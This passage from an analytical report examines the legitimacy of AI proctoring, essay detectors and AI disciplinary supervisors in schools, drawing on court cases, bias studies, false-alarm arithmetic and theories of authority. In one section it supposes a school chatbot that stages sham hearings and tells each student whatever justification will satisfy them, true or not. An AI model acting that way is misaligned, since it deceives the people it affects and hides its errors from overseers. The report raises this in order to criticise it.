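Participants' comfort also depended on the kind of monitoring. About half were comfortable with a browser that blocks other websites, but only about a quarter were comfortable with webcam or screen recording. Blocking websites, like the unique test versions in Indonesia's national exams, removes an opportunity to cheat without anyone having to watch. Participants were more troubled by being on camera. One said, "I feared that any little movement or sound may trigger the system", and another felt a need to "perform in a certain way" in case someone was watching.

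Many teachers shared the students' unease. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) reports privacy concerns both among educators who used online proctoring and among those who did not. A teacher who uses a tool despite such doubts is not in a strong position to persuade students that it is legitimate.

### A search of a student's bedroom

Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, took the objection about the home to federal court. In early 2021 Ogletree was living with three relatives, and the bedroom was the only suitable place to take a remote test. In January Ogletree objected to a line in a syllabus that let proctors ask to see students' surroundings, and the professor removed it. About two hours before a test in February, the university's testing office emailed to say that a proctor would check the surroundings after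 all.

Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around the room and there was no time to secure them, but complied when the proctor asked for a scan. The scan took less than a minute. Other students taking the test could see it, and an outside company kept the recording.

Ogletree sued, and in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), Judge J. Philip Calabrese held that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which binds public universities. He weighed the student's privacy and the nature of the intrusion against the university's purpose and how well scans served it. He accepted that the university had a legitimate interest in honest exams and that this scan was minimally intrusive.

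But the scan took place in a home, where the law protects privacy most strongly. The university had also given short notice and left the use of scans to individual professors and proctors, who applied the policy unevenly. It offered little evidence that scans do more than possibly deter cheating. Ogletree's lawyers pointed out that a student could simply leave notes or a phone in another room.

Cleveland State argued that scans were routine and that students commonly went along with them. Ogletree was the only student on record as objecting, and the proctor had never had a student refuse. Judge Calabrese replied that a practice can violate an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable even if nearly all students accept it. In this report's terms, compliance and perceived legitimacy did not establish rightful legitimacy.

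Judge Calabrese barred Cleveland State from violating Ogletree's rights but declined to extend the order to other students, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Cleveland State Student Wins Court Ban on Dorm Room Exam Scans* (2022). The university appealed, and the appeal closed in December 2023, according to the court records site PacerMonitor. The decision no longer stands because it was vacated for procedural reasons, as Benne explains in *The Constitution and Online Exams*.

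Benne also notes that the court never considered whether Ogletree had consented by turning the camera. He argues that courts should consider teachers' power over students and require that students know they have the right to refuse. A person ran the scan, so the court did not have to rule on AI. But the automated programs Cleveland State used, Respondus and Honorlock, prompt students for the same scan.

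### Faces the software could not find

When law student Areeb Khan tried to log in for a practice bar exam, the software reported that the lighting was too poor to identify his face. He moved to the bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, but still could not log in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*, he began to suspect that the problem was his dark skin.

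Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) tested this suspicion with real exams in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*. They used reports from Respondus Monitor, a program used by at least 1,500 universities, on 357 students in four science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020. They sorted the students by skin tone, using the photograph each student took at the start of the exam.

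| | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of the exam flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The software also gave each student a low, medium or high priority for review. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely than the others to receive a medium or high priority. Women with darker skin fared worst, with 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin.

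To check whether cheating explained these differences, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed Black students, and found no significant difference between groups. Students in all groups leaned on their hands, shifted about and left the frame at similar rates.

Lighting may account for part of the gap. Students with darker or medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side, which makes a face harder to detect, but the difference was small. The darker-skinned group had only 41 students, so a few who received dozens of flags could have raised its average a good deal. The software may also have changed since fall 2020. However, *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) also found that exam software flags students with certain skin tones more readily.

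It is also unclear from the Louisville recordings whether the flags were useful. Of the 12 students who seemed to be cheating, eight had a low priority score. An instructor who reviewed only the medium and high scores would have missed those eight and spent time on students whose faces the camera had lost.

A procedure is less neutral if it makes more mistakes about people with dark skin, and a student can object to that while accepting that every procedure makes some mistakes. Software makers could reduce the gap by training the software on more varied faces. But Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that equal performance alone would not make AI in education just, because it does not settle whether schools should use the system for that purpose at all.

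### Flags without a hearing

The companies' main defense was that a person decides whether a student cheated. ProctorU cast doubt on this in 2021, when it stopped selling proctoring that relied on AI alone. In the announcement, Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI*, the company said that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. It cited a University of Iowa audit in which faculty had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions.

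According to Higher Ed Dive, ProctorU's two other reasons were that the technology created more chances to implicate students unfairly and that it added to instructors' work. ProctorU had a commercial reason to criticize the cheaper product because it also sold supervision by human proctors, but it was admitting a failing in its own service.

EFF concluded that colleges had been punishing students based on unreviewed flags, perhaps most of the time. The 11% figure does not show this, because an instructor who never opens the report may also never accuse anyone. In that case the flag does no direct harm, but the student has sat through an anxious exam for nothing. Both possibilities weaken the case for the software. If instructors act on flags without checking them, students have no fair hearing, and if instructors ignore the flags, the monitoring deters only students who do not know the flags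 are ignored.

Software can also flag too many students for each to get a careful hearing. When ExamSoft supervised the 2020 bar exam online, its software flagged more than a third of the examinees it supervised, according to EFF. EFF pressed the authorities to give examinees more time and information to defend themselves. If a third of a class of 300 each needed a 20-minute hearing, the instructor would spend over 33 hours on hearings for one exam.

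Students also objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Petitioners at the New Jersey Institute of Technology wrote that they had agreed to take classes online but not to have their privacy invaded. CUNY's decision addressed this objection by letting students refuse the software, whatever they thought of its accuracy.

### Detectors that accuse writers

Now that exam halls have reopened, the most common automated accusation is that a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Many detectors work by measuring how predictable the writing is. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, explains that these detectors treat varied, surprising phrasing as a sign of human writing and plain, repetitive phrasing as a sign of machine writing. An essay gives a teacher less evidence than an exam recording, because the teacher can't replay the moment when the student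 cheated.

The best AI detectors have become good. Jabarian and Imas compared several and found that one, Pangram, had almost no false alarms on medium and long passages, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. In the same tests, RoBERTa, a free open-source detector, wrongly flagged between 30% and 78% of human writing as AI-generated. Which detector a school chooses can therefore matter more than how well detectors work in general.

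Disguised AI text still sometimes gets past some detectors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors on passages by 99 authors and on AI passages written to imitate each author's style. Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 10.8%, or 6.1% and 8.8% if a verdict of "mixed" counts as a detection. A student who pastes in a chatbot's first answer is probably more likely to be caught than one who can get it to imitate an earlier essay, so detectors tend to catch the less skillful cheats.

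False alarms have also fallen unevenly. In an earlier test, detectors did far worse on essays by people writing in a second language than on essays by American pupils writing in their first. HEPI explains that careful second-language writers often use a smaller vocabulary and less varied sentences, which many detectors treat as signs of chatbot writing. As with the facial detection in Louisville, the errors affect one group more than others, and students in that group may also find it hardest to argue their case.

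### How many of the accused are innocent?

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, reported a false alarm rate of about 1% when it launched its AI detector. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at this rate, about 750 of the roughly 75,000 papers it had submitted in a year would have been wrongly flagged, and it turned the detector off in 2023.

Whether to believe an accusation depends on a different number, the share of flagged students who are innocent. Write c for the share of students who cheat, d for the share of cheats the detector catches and f for the share of honest students it flags. Then

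innocent share of the accused = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + d × c]

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of cheats and flags 2% of honest students. If 5% of 1,000 students cheat, the detector flags 40 of the 50 cheats and 19 of the 950 honest students. So 19 of the 59 flagged students, or about 32%, are innocent.

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
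|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 30% | 240 | 14 | 6% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, so a teacher should doubt a flag more in a class where fewer students cheat, though teachers don't know how many of their students do. A third of Harvard's seniors admitted to breaking an instructor's AI rules at some point in college, but the share who broke them on any single assignment would be smaller.

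The result also changes if the detector's error rate differs between groups of students. Suppose it flags 10% of honest second-language writers instead of 2%, and 5% of all second-language writers cheat, the same share as among other students. Among 1,000 second-language writers, it would flag 40 who cheated and 95 who didn't, so 70% of the accused would be innocent. A flag would then be poor evidence against a second-language writer, though fairly good evidence against other students.

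Small risks of a false alarm also add up over a degree. If a student submits 40 honest essays and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. In practice the errors are probably not independent, so some honest students would never get a flag, and others, whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, would get several.

Talking to accused students before punishing them can prevent many false accusations from standing. Suppose a teacher talks to each of the 59 accused students, clears nine in ten of the innocent and mistakenly clears one in ten of the cheats. That leaves 36 cheats and about two innocent students, so the innocent share falls from 32% to 5%. Ahmed Elbanna, an engineering professor at Illinois, did something similar with all his students during the pandemic, grading take-home exams in one-on-one meetings of 15 to 20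 minutes where each student explained the solution.

### Proving one's innocence

Several universities have followed Vanderbilt in disabling Turnitin's AI detection, including Curtin University in Australia, which did so from January 2026. Where detectors remain, honest students have a reason to keep evidence that they did their own work. In 2025 The New York Times reported that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received a zero after Turnitin's detector flagged her work. She got her grade back by sending her department 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes. For a later assignment, she recorded a 93-minute video of herself writing.

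This student was now doing the surveillance herself. She had to prove her innocence, when the university should have had to show that she cheated. Students may also avoid plain sentences or phrases associated with chatbots to escape suspicion, even though no rule forbids them. This chilling effect on style could make their writing worse.

Courts are more likely to accept an accusation when a teacher has checked it. In Hingham, Massachusetts, parents sued after their son's high school punished him for using AI in a history project. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to suspend the punishment while the case continued. The inquiry began when Turnitin flagged the work, but the teacher also checked the document's editing history, which showed that the student had spent far less time on it than his classmates spent on theirs. The work also cited books that do not exist.

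Some students have asked to help write the rules instead. *Meet the Students Resisting the Dark Side of AI* (Mollenkamp, 2025) describes Deeksha Vaidyanathan's high school in California, where some teachers allowed AI and others banned it and relied on surveillance tools to catch students who used it. She worked with the district's chief technology officer for six months, surveying students and teachers, and the policy they wrote passed. This met the objection that students had no say, but a policy they helped write could still rely on an unreliable detector.

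### Objecting and obeying

The 60,000 signatures were a lot for a campaign about exam software, but even if each came from a different student, only about 0.3% of the roughly 19 million college students in the United States signed. The others may have approved of automated proctoring, never seen a petition, or thought signing was pointless. The protests are good evidence that many students did not accept automated proctoring, but they are not enough to estimate how many.

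Students' objections to proctoring are not evidence that they broke more rules. Nearly all of Balash and colleagues' participants had to take the proctored exam and did so. Of the 102, 65 said proctoring made them less likely to cheat and 53 said it was too invasive, so at least 16 must have said both. Proctoring seems to have deterred those students even though they did not see it as legitimate. However, the students were describing their own intentions, and few people tell a researcher that they plan to cheat.

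Petitioners also made their requests to their universities, which suggests they still recognized the universities' right to decide. At Illinois, they accepted the rule against cheating but rejected one way of enforcing it.

Resentment could still lead students to cheat on work that nobody monitors. If proctoring lowers a student's M, the felt obligation and social expectation in the earlier worked example, the effect should appear in homework and essays, not in the proctored exam. CUNY students gained the right to refuse proctoring while many students elsewhere did not, so researchers could have tested this by comparing copied homework at CUNY and similar universities before and after the decision. Teaching was changing in many other ways that year, though, so the result might have been hard to interpret.

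## What would give an AI system a right to be obeyed?

Whether Illinois was entitled to use Proctorio depends on what justifies giving anyone power over other people. A poll of how many students agreed with the petition against the software could not have settled that. Philosophers have mostly asked what justifies such power in the case of states.

Suppose an AI supervisor at a high school scans a student's messages, finds that she let a classmate copy her homework, and gives her an hour's detention on Thursday. The accusation is true, and no teacher has reviewed it. She may have good reasons to attend, such as avoiding a worse punishment. If the AI has authority over her, the order itself also gives her a reason to attend, even if she thinks it unwise.

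### Better judgment than one's own

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. On his service conception, an authority must serve the people it directs. Its order binds a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by obeying it than by relying on her own judgment, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself. The order then replaces her own weighing of those reasons.

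The student has reasons to accept some penalty, since she helped a classmate cheat and owes the others a fair contest. She is also a biased judge of her own case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that students who decide for themselves whether they deserve a detention are right 50 times in 100, and the program is right 80 times. Students would then be right more often by following the program, even though it would be wrong in 20 cases.

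An innocent student usually knows that she is innocent. The program has no stake in the result, but this advantage doesn't help her when it has the facts wrong. Any reason for her to serve an undeserved detention would have to come from the value of having a procedure that settles disputes, so the procedure has to be a decent one.

Many philosophers think good judgment is not enough to give someone a right to be obeyed. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine someone who would manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does. That gives them no right to take it over. Raz could reply that, with one's own money, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. But that reply doesn't apply to detentions, which few people think students should decide for themselves. If a retired judge with a superb record began handing out detentions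 at the school, students could reasonably ask who had appointed her.

Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception cannot explain why democratic decisions would be sounder than others, or why people should comply with them for reasons other than their results.

### Authorization, a say and reasons

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks whether people use power for the proper ends, in the proper way, and with the right to use it. Using power wisely does not by itself give someone that right. Even if a dictator is wise and kind, Lazar writes, people have good reason to overthrow him. He thinks that when power governs people and the stakes are high, the right to use it must come from democratic authorization.

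For the detention, this means someone answerable to voters, such as an elected school board, would have to put the program in charge. In Lawrence, the board did not vote on the change of monitoring company, although a board can delegate purchasing. Using power in the right way also requires public rules that the school applies consistently, a chance for the student to see the evidence and defend herself, and a way to challenge whoever is in charge.

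Lazar also argues that authority cannot be secret. He imagines a town that lets a computer pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town did choose her, but nobody can check, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to give her authority has failed. A detention notice from software has the same problem if neither students nor parents can find out who gave the software the job of issuing it.

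Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and Lazar thinks they owe this to the whole community as well as to the person affected. They don't have to explain how a neural network works internally. For the detention, the school should be able to show which rule applied, what the evidence was, whether similar students were treated similarly, and who authorized the system. In the Australian "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of notices demanding repayment of benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system had improperly averaged people's incomes.

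One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would take the more effective treatment even if nobody understood how it worked. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials and usually want what their patients want. A school can check whether two essays match, but no trial can establish whether a student meant to cheat, and the company that sells the software has its own interests.

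Another objection is that people cannot fully explain their decisions either. Lazar answers that a teacher can state the rule and the evidence without analyzing her private motives. A program that records its rule and evidence could explain a decision better than a teacher who says only that she has had enough.

Explanation does not settle how many innocent students a school may punish for each cheat it catches. The AI detector in the earlier example flagged 19 innocent students and 40 cheats, and reasonable parents could disagree about whether that was acceptable. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that officials can find reasons everyone would accept on questions this specific. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, they conclude that democratic authorization is the more promising basis, because it gives people equal influence even when they disagree.

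People may want a say mainly for the outcomes it gets them. In an experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money, owed 30% of it in tax and could pay for influence over which charity received the tax. The more influence they had, the more honestly they paid the tax. But most of them expected other people to choose charities they also liked, so the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence to direct the money. Students might likewise value a vote on an AI supervisor because they expect to vote it down.

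### Power that answers to nobody

On a relational account, the detention could be wrong even if the student deserves it and the board approved the program, because the program has power over her and she has none over it. A teacher also has power over her, but she can appeal to his conscience, complain about him and perhaps make him apologize. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it loses nothing if she rejects it. If a person is responsible for the program, hears her complaint and takes the blame for mistakes, most of this objection disappears.

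In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part and understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is space. This is efficient, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. A school that let a program weigh years of messages, grades and attendance could end up with detentions that no teacher can explain.

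Danaher doesn't conclude that institutions should abandon such systems. He gives weight to both outcomes and procedures, and he takes seriously the argument that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. That argument has some force in schools. At the middle school Yeager and colleagues studied, a much larger share of African American than White students had been in trouble for defiance, which teachers judge for themselves. But Danaher notes that programs can copy human bias, and the Louisville proctoring software shows that they can also introduce new errors.

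Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies. He argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of what rulers owe the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to algorithms with less force, and critics need other grounds for calling them illegitimate. This is a difficulty if an algorithm governs on its own, but it matters less in a school, because the board and the principal have duties whatever software they use.

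### Whose authority is it?

According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), someone has legal authority only if a rule of a particular legal system gives it to them, and they have it only over certain people and certain matters. In principle, a state could give a program the power to issue detentions, as it does teachers. Without such a rule, a detention notice from the program has no legal force unless someone with the power to issue detentions adopts it.

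A program can have power over people without any rule that gives it that power. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. If the detention program applies a fixed list of rules, it is a tool and the power belongs to the school. If it learns its own criteria and issues detentions faster than staff can check them, it may hold power itself. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already hold such power. Having power would not entitle the detention program to obedience, and it would weaken the school's claim to be the one deciding who gets detention.

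German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, traces authority strictly back to voters. They elect a parliament, which puts a government in office, and the government's officials act under laws parliament has passed. A private body may exercise state power only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. An American school has a similar chain from voters to the board, the principal and the teacher, but a software company has no obvious place in it.

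Yet the company may make some of the most important choices. If it decides how explicit a joke must be before the program treats it as a threat, it is making school policy. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a new holder of power needs its own justification, even if the institution that hired it was already legitimate. Their example is Northpointe, whose secret risk scores influence American judges' decisions about whom to detain before trial.

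Language models have built-in value judgments. Engel and his co-authors gave four models three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person can die to save five. In two of them, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models were willing. Telling the models which moral theory to follow changed the answers of some but hardly affected others. Two schools with identical handbooks could therefore apply different standards if they bought different models.

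### Children who cannot refuse

Consent is the simplest way to justify power over an adult, but it hardly works in schools. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that consent must be informed and voluntary. A ten-year-old cannot judge what a scanning program may do with her messages, and a child who has to attend school cannot leave to avoid it. Her parents may have no real choice either, because any public school without such software might be too far away, and poor families have the fewest alternatives.

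Adults may direct children without their consent, as when parents set a toddler's bedtime, because children cannot yet look after their own interests and because other children need protection. Lazar notes that parental power still has to meet some form of the standards that apply to state power, though they seem less exacting for parents.

The reasons for this power also limit it. It covers what benefits the child or protects others, and it shrinks as the child grows up. Parents may read a six-year-old's messages, but they need a much better reason to read a 17-year-old's. The state may require children to get an education, and a school may require what is necessary for teaching and good order. That covers a detention for sharing homework, but mostly not scanning a diary that a student keeps at home. In *Mahanoy*, the Supreme Court treated students' off-campus speech as normally their parents'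 responsibility.

Raz's account applies more easily to children than to adults, because children are more often wrong about what they have reason to do. But children also have to learn to judge for themselves. If a program catches every small breach of the rules, students get little practice behaving well without it. This is a reason to give an AI supervisor less authority over older students, even if it remains a better judge than they are.

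Parents can agree to some things on a child's behalf, but a school can't assume they will. Most parents in CDT's survey said they would opt their child out of an algorithm that determines disciplinary measures. A school that gives parents no way to opt out doesn't have their consent, so it has to rely on its authority from voters and on good reasons.

### Parents against Google

A lawsuit filed on December 1, 2026, raises the question of compulsion, though it concerns AI tools and not discipline. According to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), parents from eight states asked a federal court in Marshall, Texas, to make Google remove its Gemini AI from its education products, but did not ask for money. Less than a month earlier, Google had said that students using its classroom software could not use its search engine unless their school system also opted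 in to AI.

The parents' lawyers accuse Google of using its monopoly to coerce schools. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) quotes one of the lawyers saying parents "deserve to have a say" in their children's upbringing, education and safety. Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it cannot take AI out of its search products.

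A school board that freely chose Gemini could have a democratic claim to require its use over some parents' objections, just as it can choose a textbook they dislike. The claim is weaker if the board agreed only because refusing would cost students a search engine they depend on. Whether a district can realistically refuse may depend on its size. Los Angeles turned off Google's AI summaries on school devices, and a district official said it was not bound to Google's products. In September, Los Angeles and New York had both suspended students' use of generative AI for a year. A small district may find it much harder to switch, since Chromebooks are used in about 80% of American classrooms, according to the lawsuit.

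### Legitimacy made to order

A school could also win students' acceptance without earning it. The detention program could write kindly, use the student's name, invite her to explain and thank her for her honesty, then confirm the detention as it does in every case. She may still feel that the school has treated her fairly.

The experiments on fairness support this worry. In the stories Chen and colleagues used, the decision always went against the man, yet people rated it fairer when he had a hearing. They had no reason to think the hearing was a sham, but a student dealing with a polite program may have no reason to suspect one either. Henning and Langenbach found that a bare statement that an official had followed regulations could raise fairness ratings as much as a real explanation. If a school uses such ratings to improve its system, it may find that making the system polite raises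 them with less staff time than correcting mistakes would.

Stone and Mittelstadt call the result a veneer of legitimacy and give several reasons AI makes it more likely. People stop questioning systems they use every day, a computer's decision looks objective, and companies keep the details secret. They note that the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until the companies' misconduct came out. Engel adds that governments routinely manage how people see them and could use AI to tailor the message to each person. A school's chatbot could justify a detention to each student in the way most likely to satisfy that student, whether or not it gave the real reason.

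A sham hearing also removes a way to correct errors. If the innocent students in the detector example all feel that the school heard them out, few will complain, and the board may never learn that the detector is wrong about a third of the students it accuses.

A polite system is better than a rude one because courtesy is part of treating people properly, but it doesn't make up for a hearing that cannot change anything. Stone and Mittelstadt defend the study of public belief because institutions that need public support may improve their conduct to keep it, and campaigners can use lost support to force change. Engel observes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, so a school that fakes its hearings risks losing trust, though this deters the school only if someone can find out.

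A better test is whether students would still accept the system if they knew how it worked. A student who learned that the hearing had never overturned a detention would probably feel deceived, while one who learned that it overturned one in four might trust it more. Meeting Lazar's demand that people be able to check those who govern them would make this test possible. Passing it would not prove that the school was entitled to use the program, because students can knowingly accept a bad arrangement.

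### Deferring too readily

The opposite worry is that people will obey machines without being persuaded. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza and colleagues, 2026) begins with a television sketch in which a hospital clerk proposes a joint replacement for a child who has come for a routine procedure. When the mother protests, the clerk tells her that "the computer says no". Cabitza and colleagues use "algority" to mean the tendency to treat an algorithm's output as authoritative where one might otherwise defer to a human expert.

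Cabitza and colleagues surveyed 610 people in Italian between late 2022 and early 2024, beginning with computer science students in Milan. People who trusted automation more were more willing to let AI replace experts (a correlation of 0.26) and to prefer AI for criminal judgments (0.18). Trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in willingness to let AI replace experts, and the researchers consider the practical differences minimal. People who attached more importance to authority were slightly less inclined to want an AI judge (−0.11), so respect for authority does not seem to carry over to machines.

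The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether people obey a machine that is wrong. The Polish experiment in which participants gave electric shocks on a robot's orders is more alarming on that point, though participants obeyed a professor just as readily. Most machine-authority experiments found people about as willing to obey a machine as a person, or somewhat less willing. The evidence therefore points more to people deferring too much in general than to a special weakness for machines.

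Deference can also be reasonable. On Raz's account, people should follow a better judge than themselves, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey. But a model that can prove difficult theorems may still be unable to tell whether a 13-year-old meant a threat. Deferring to it is reasonable only on the kinds of question where someone has checked its answers.

In a school, the teacher's deference may do more harm than the student's. In the detector example, a teacher who talked to the accused students cleared most of the innocent ones, but a teacher who assumed the program was right would clear none, and her signature would make each detention look like a person's decision. Telling everyone how often the program is wrong would make both teachers and students less deferential. It might also make the program seem less legitimate, which gives a school that mainly wants people to accept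 the program a reason to withhold the error rate.

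## How should AI systems that supervise or discipline people be deployed?

A school or employer that deploys an AI supervisor has several choices to make, including whether to publish the program's error rate. Researchers have tested few of these choices in real schools. For each choice, the table gives the option that the evidence or the argument favors, and the basis for it.

| Choice | Favored option | What it rests on |
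|---|---|---|
| What to watch, and when | Remove chances to cheat first, then watch only exams or the school day | Two national exam reforms; a survey for the hours |
| Help or punishment | Separate channels for each | Experiments on imagined jobs; mostly argument |
| What to tell people | The rule, what the program records, how often it errs and the reasons in each case | Experiments for the reasons; principle for the rest |
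| Who decides | A person, before any penalty | Experiments on imagined cases; a survey of parents |
| How to appeal | A hearing that can change the result | Principle; experiments show only that hearings seem fair |
| Who has a say | The elected board, after consulting the people under supervision | Principle |
| When to switch it off | On a fixed date, after a trial without it | Principle |

### What to watch, and for what purpose

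The strongest evidence comes from real exams. When Indonesia gave each student a different test, inflated scores fell without closer supervision. In Romania, cameras made the threat of punishment more effective. A school should therefore redesign a test before buying software to monitor students.

The only evidence on which hours schools should monitor is opinion. Students in CDT's survey were much more comfortable with monitoring during school hours than around the clock, which fits the principle that a school has less authority over students once they go home. But a school that scans only during school hours will miss what a suicidal student types at night. If it scans at night for that reason, it should pay someone to read the alerts then, instead of sending them straight to the police.

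People in the experiments on imagined jobs preferred feedback to evaluation, but that doesn't show that students would behave better if monitoring were used to help rather than discipline them. A better reason to separate help from discipline is that a student who expects to be suspended for mentioning drugs won't mention them, so no alert will reach the counselor. A school could send safety alerts only to counselors and forbid their use in discipline unless someone else is in danger. In the survey, students were about as comfortable with monitoring for cheating as for suicide risk, which doesn't support the separation.

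### What to tell people, and how they can object

A hidden camera catches cheats but doesn't deter them, so even a school that cares only about deterrence has to tell students it is watching. Exaggerating what the software can see may improve behavior further, since the five-year-olds in Osaka who overestimated what the online proctor could see probably behaved better as a result. But students who think the software sees everything may also hold back lawful messages, and they will trust the school less when they learn the truth.

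Giving people the reasons for a decision has firmer support. Individual explanations narrowed the fairness gap in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, although the participants were judging letters addressed to strangers.

Since even a sham hearing can raise fairness ratings, a school should check its appeals by counting how many succeed. Human Rights Watch surveyed people in Texas who work through apps such as Uber's. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The others may have been guilty or given up on appealing. A worker who wins an appeal after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income, so a penalty should wait until the appeal is decided unless someone is in danger.

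The case for giving people a say is based almost entirely on principle. Students could help choose what an exam program looks for, while the board remains responsible for the choice. Having students present when a school buys software also makes it more likely that someone will ask who owns the data, which nobody at Brookdale had done.

An end date forces a school to review a system whose uses may have grown, as Brookdale's did when lessons moved online. Before that date, the school could switch the software off for a term in half its classes, chosen at random. If those students behave as well as the others, the software was probably not the reason for their good behavior. If they behave worse, the school has learned how much their behavior depended on being watched, but not whether being watched had weakened their own reasons for behaving well. To learn that, it would need to compare them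 with classes that never had the software.

### Does human review become a formality?

The most common safeguard is to have a person review the program's decision before anyone is penalized, but the reviewer may approve whatever the program proposes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, gives several examples of weak human oversight. Police in Durham, England, used a program that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the program. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

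Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from an AI's mistakes. In a study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of how experienced they were.

The closest evidence on schools comes from Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI, and let them revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label said AI. For example, if they left a person's harsh score 10 points too low, they would leave the AI's about 12 points too low. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. This is a problem for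 discipline, because the AI errors that experts corrected less were the ones that hurt the student. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

Weak review can also make people trust a system more than it deserves. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations raised their preference for using it by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. Together with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, this suggests that a school could seem more legitimate by adding a token reviewer who corrects no mistakes.

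Human reviewers do sometimes overrule these systems, though. Officials in Lawrence dismissed most of Gaggle's alerts. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, so a reviewer may correct errors about some students and leave the same errors about others uncorrected.

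How carefully a person reviews an AI system's decisions seems to depend on working conditions. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* simulated a welfare office, with AI agents as the reviewers, to test how the timing of advice, compressed information and heavy workloads can make a review less thorough. AI agents may not behave like human reviewers, but the simulation suggests that a school could show reviewers the student's work before the program's verdict, give them enough time for each case and let them dismiss a flag without having to defend the decision.

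The school can then check the reviewer's work. In the earlier detector example, a careful reviewer would overturn about a third of the accusations, so one who overturns one in a hundred probably isn't reviewing them. The school could also mix in ten essays that students wrote under a teacher's supervision, marked as flagged, and count how many the reviewer clears. None of the studies tested these measures together. If a school can't carry them out, it should not use the program to punish anyone.

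### Two versions of one exam supervisor

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a course has 100 students, weekly homework and a final exam. As in the earlier worked examples, copying is worth 10 to a student, the penalty is 30, and M stands for felt obligation and social expectation combined. M is spread evenly from 0 to 20 across the class, so without supervision the 50 students with an M of at least 10 are honest.

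One version of the supervisor relies on watching. It records webcams and screens during the exam and penalizes students whose behavior it scores as cheating. It catches half the cheats and wrongly penalizes 5% of honest students, so copying adds an expected penalty of

(0.50 − 0.05) × 30 = 13.5

That exceeds the gain of 10, so everyone is honest in the exam, even students with an M of zero. Suppose the watching also lowers each student's M by 4. Then only the 30 students who started with an M of at least 14 are honest on homework, which the program doesn't watch.

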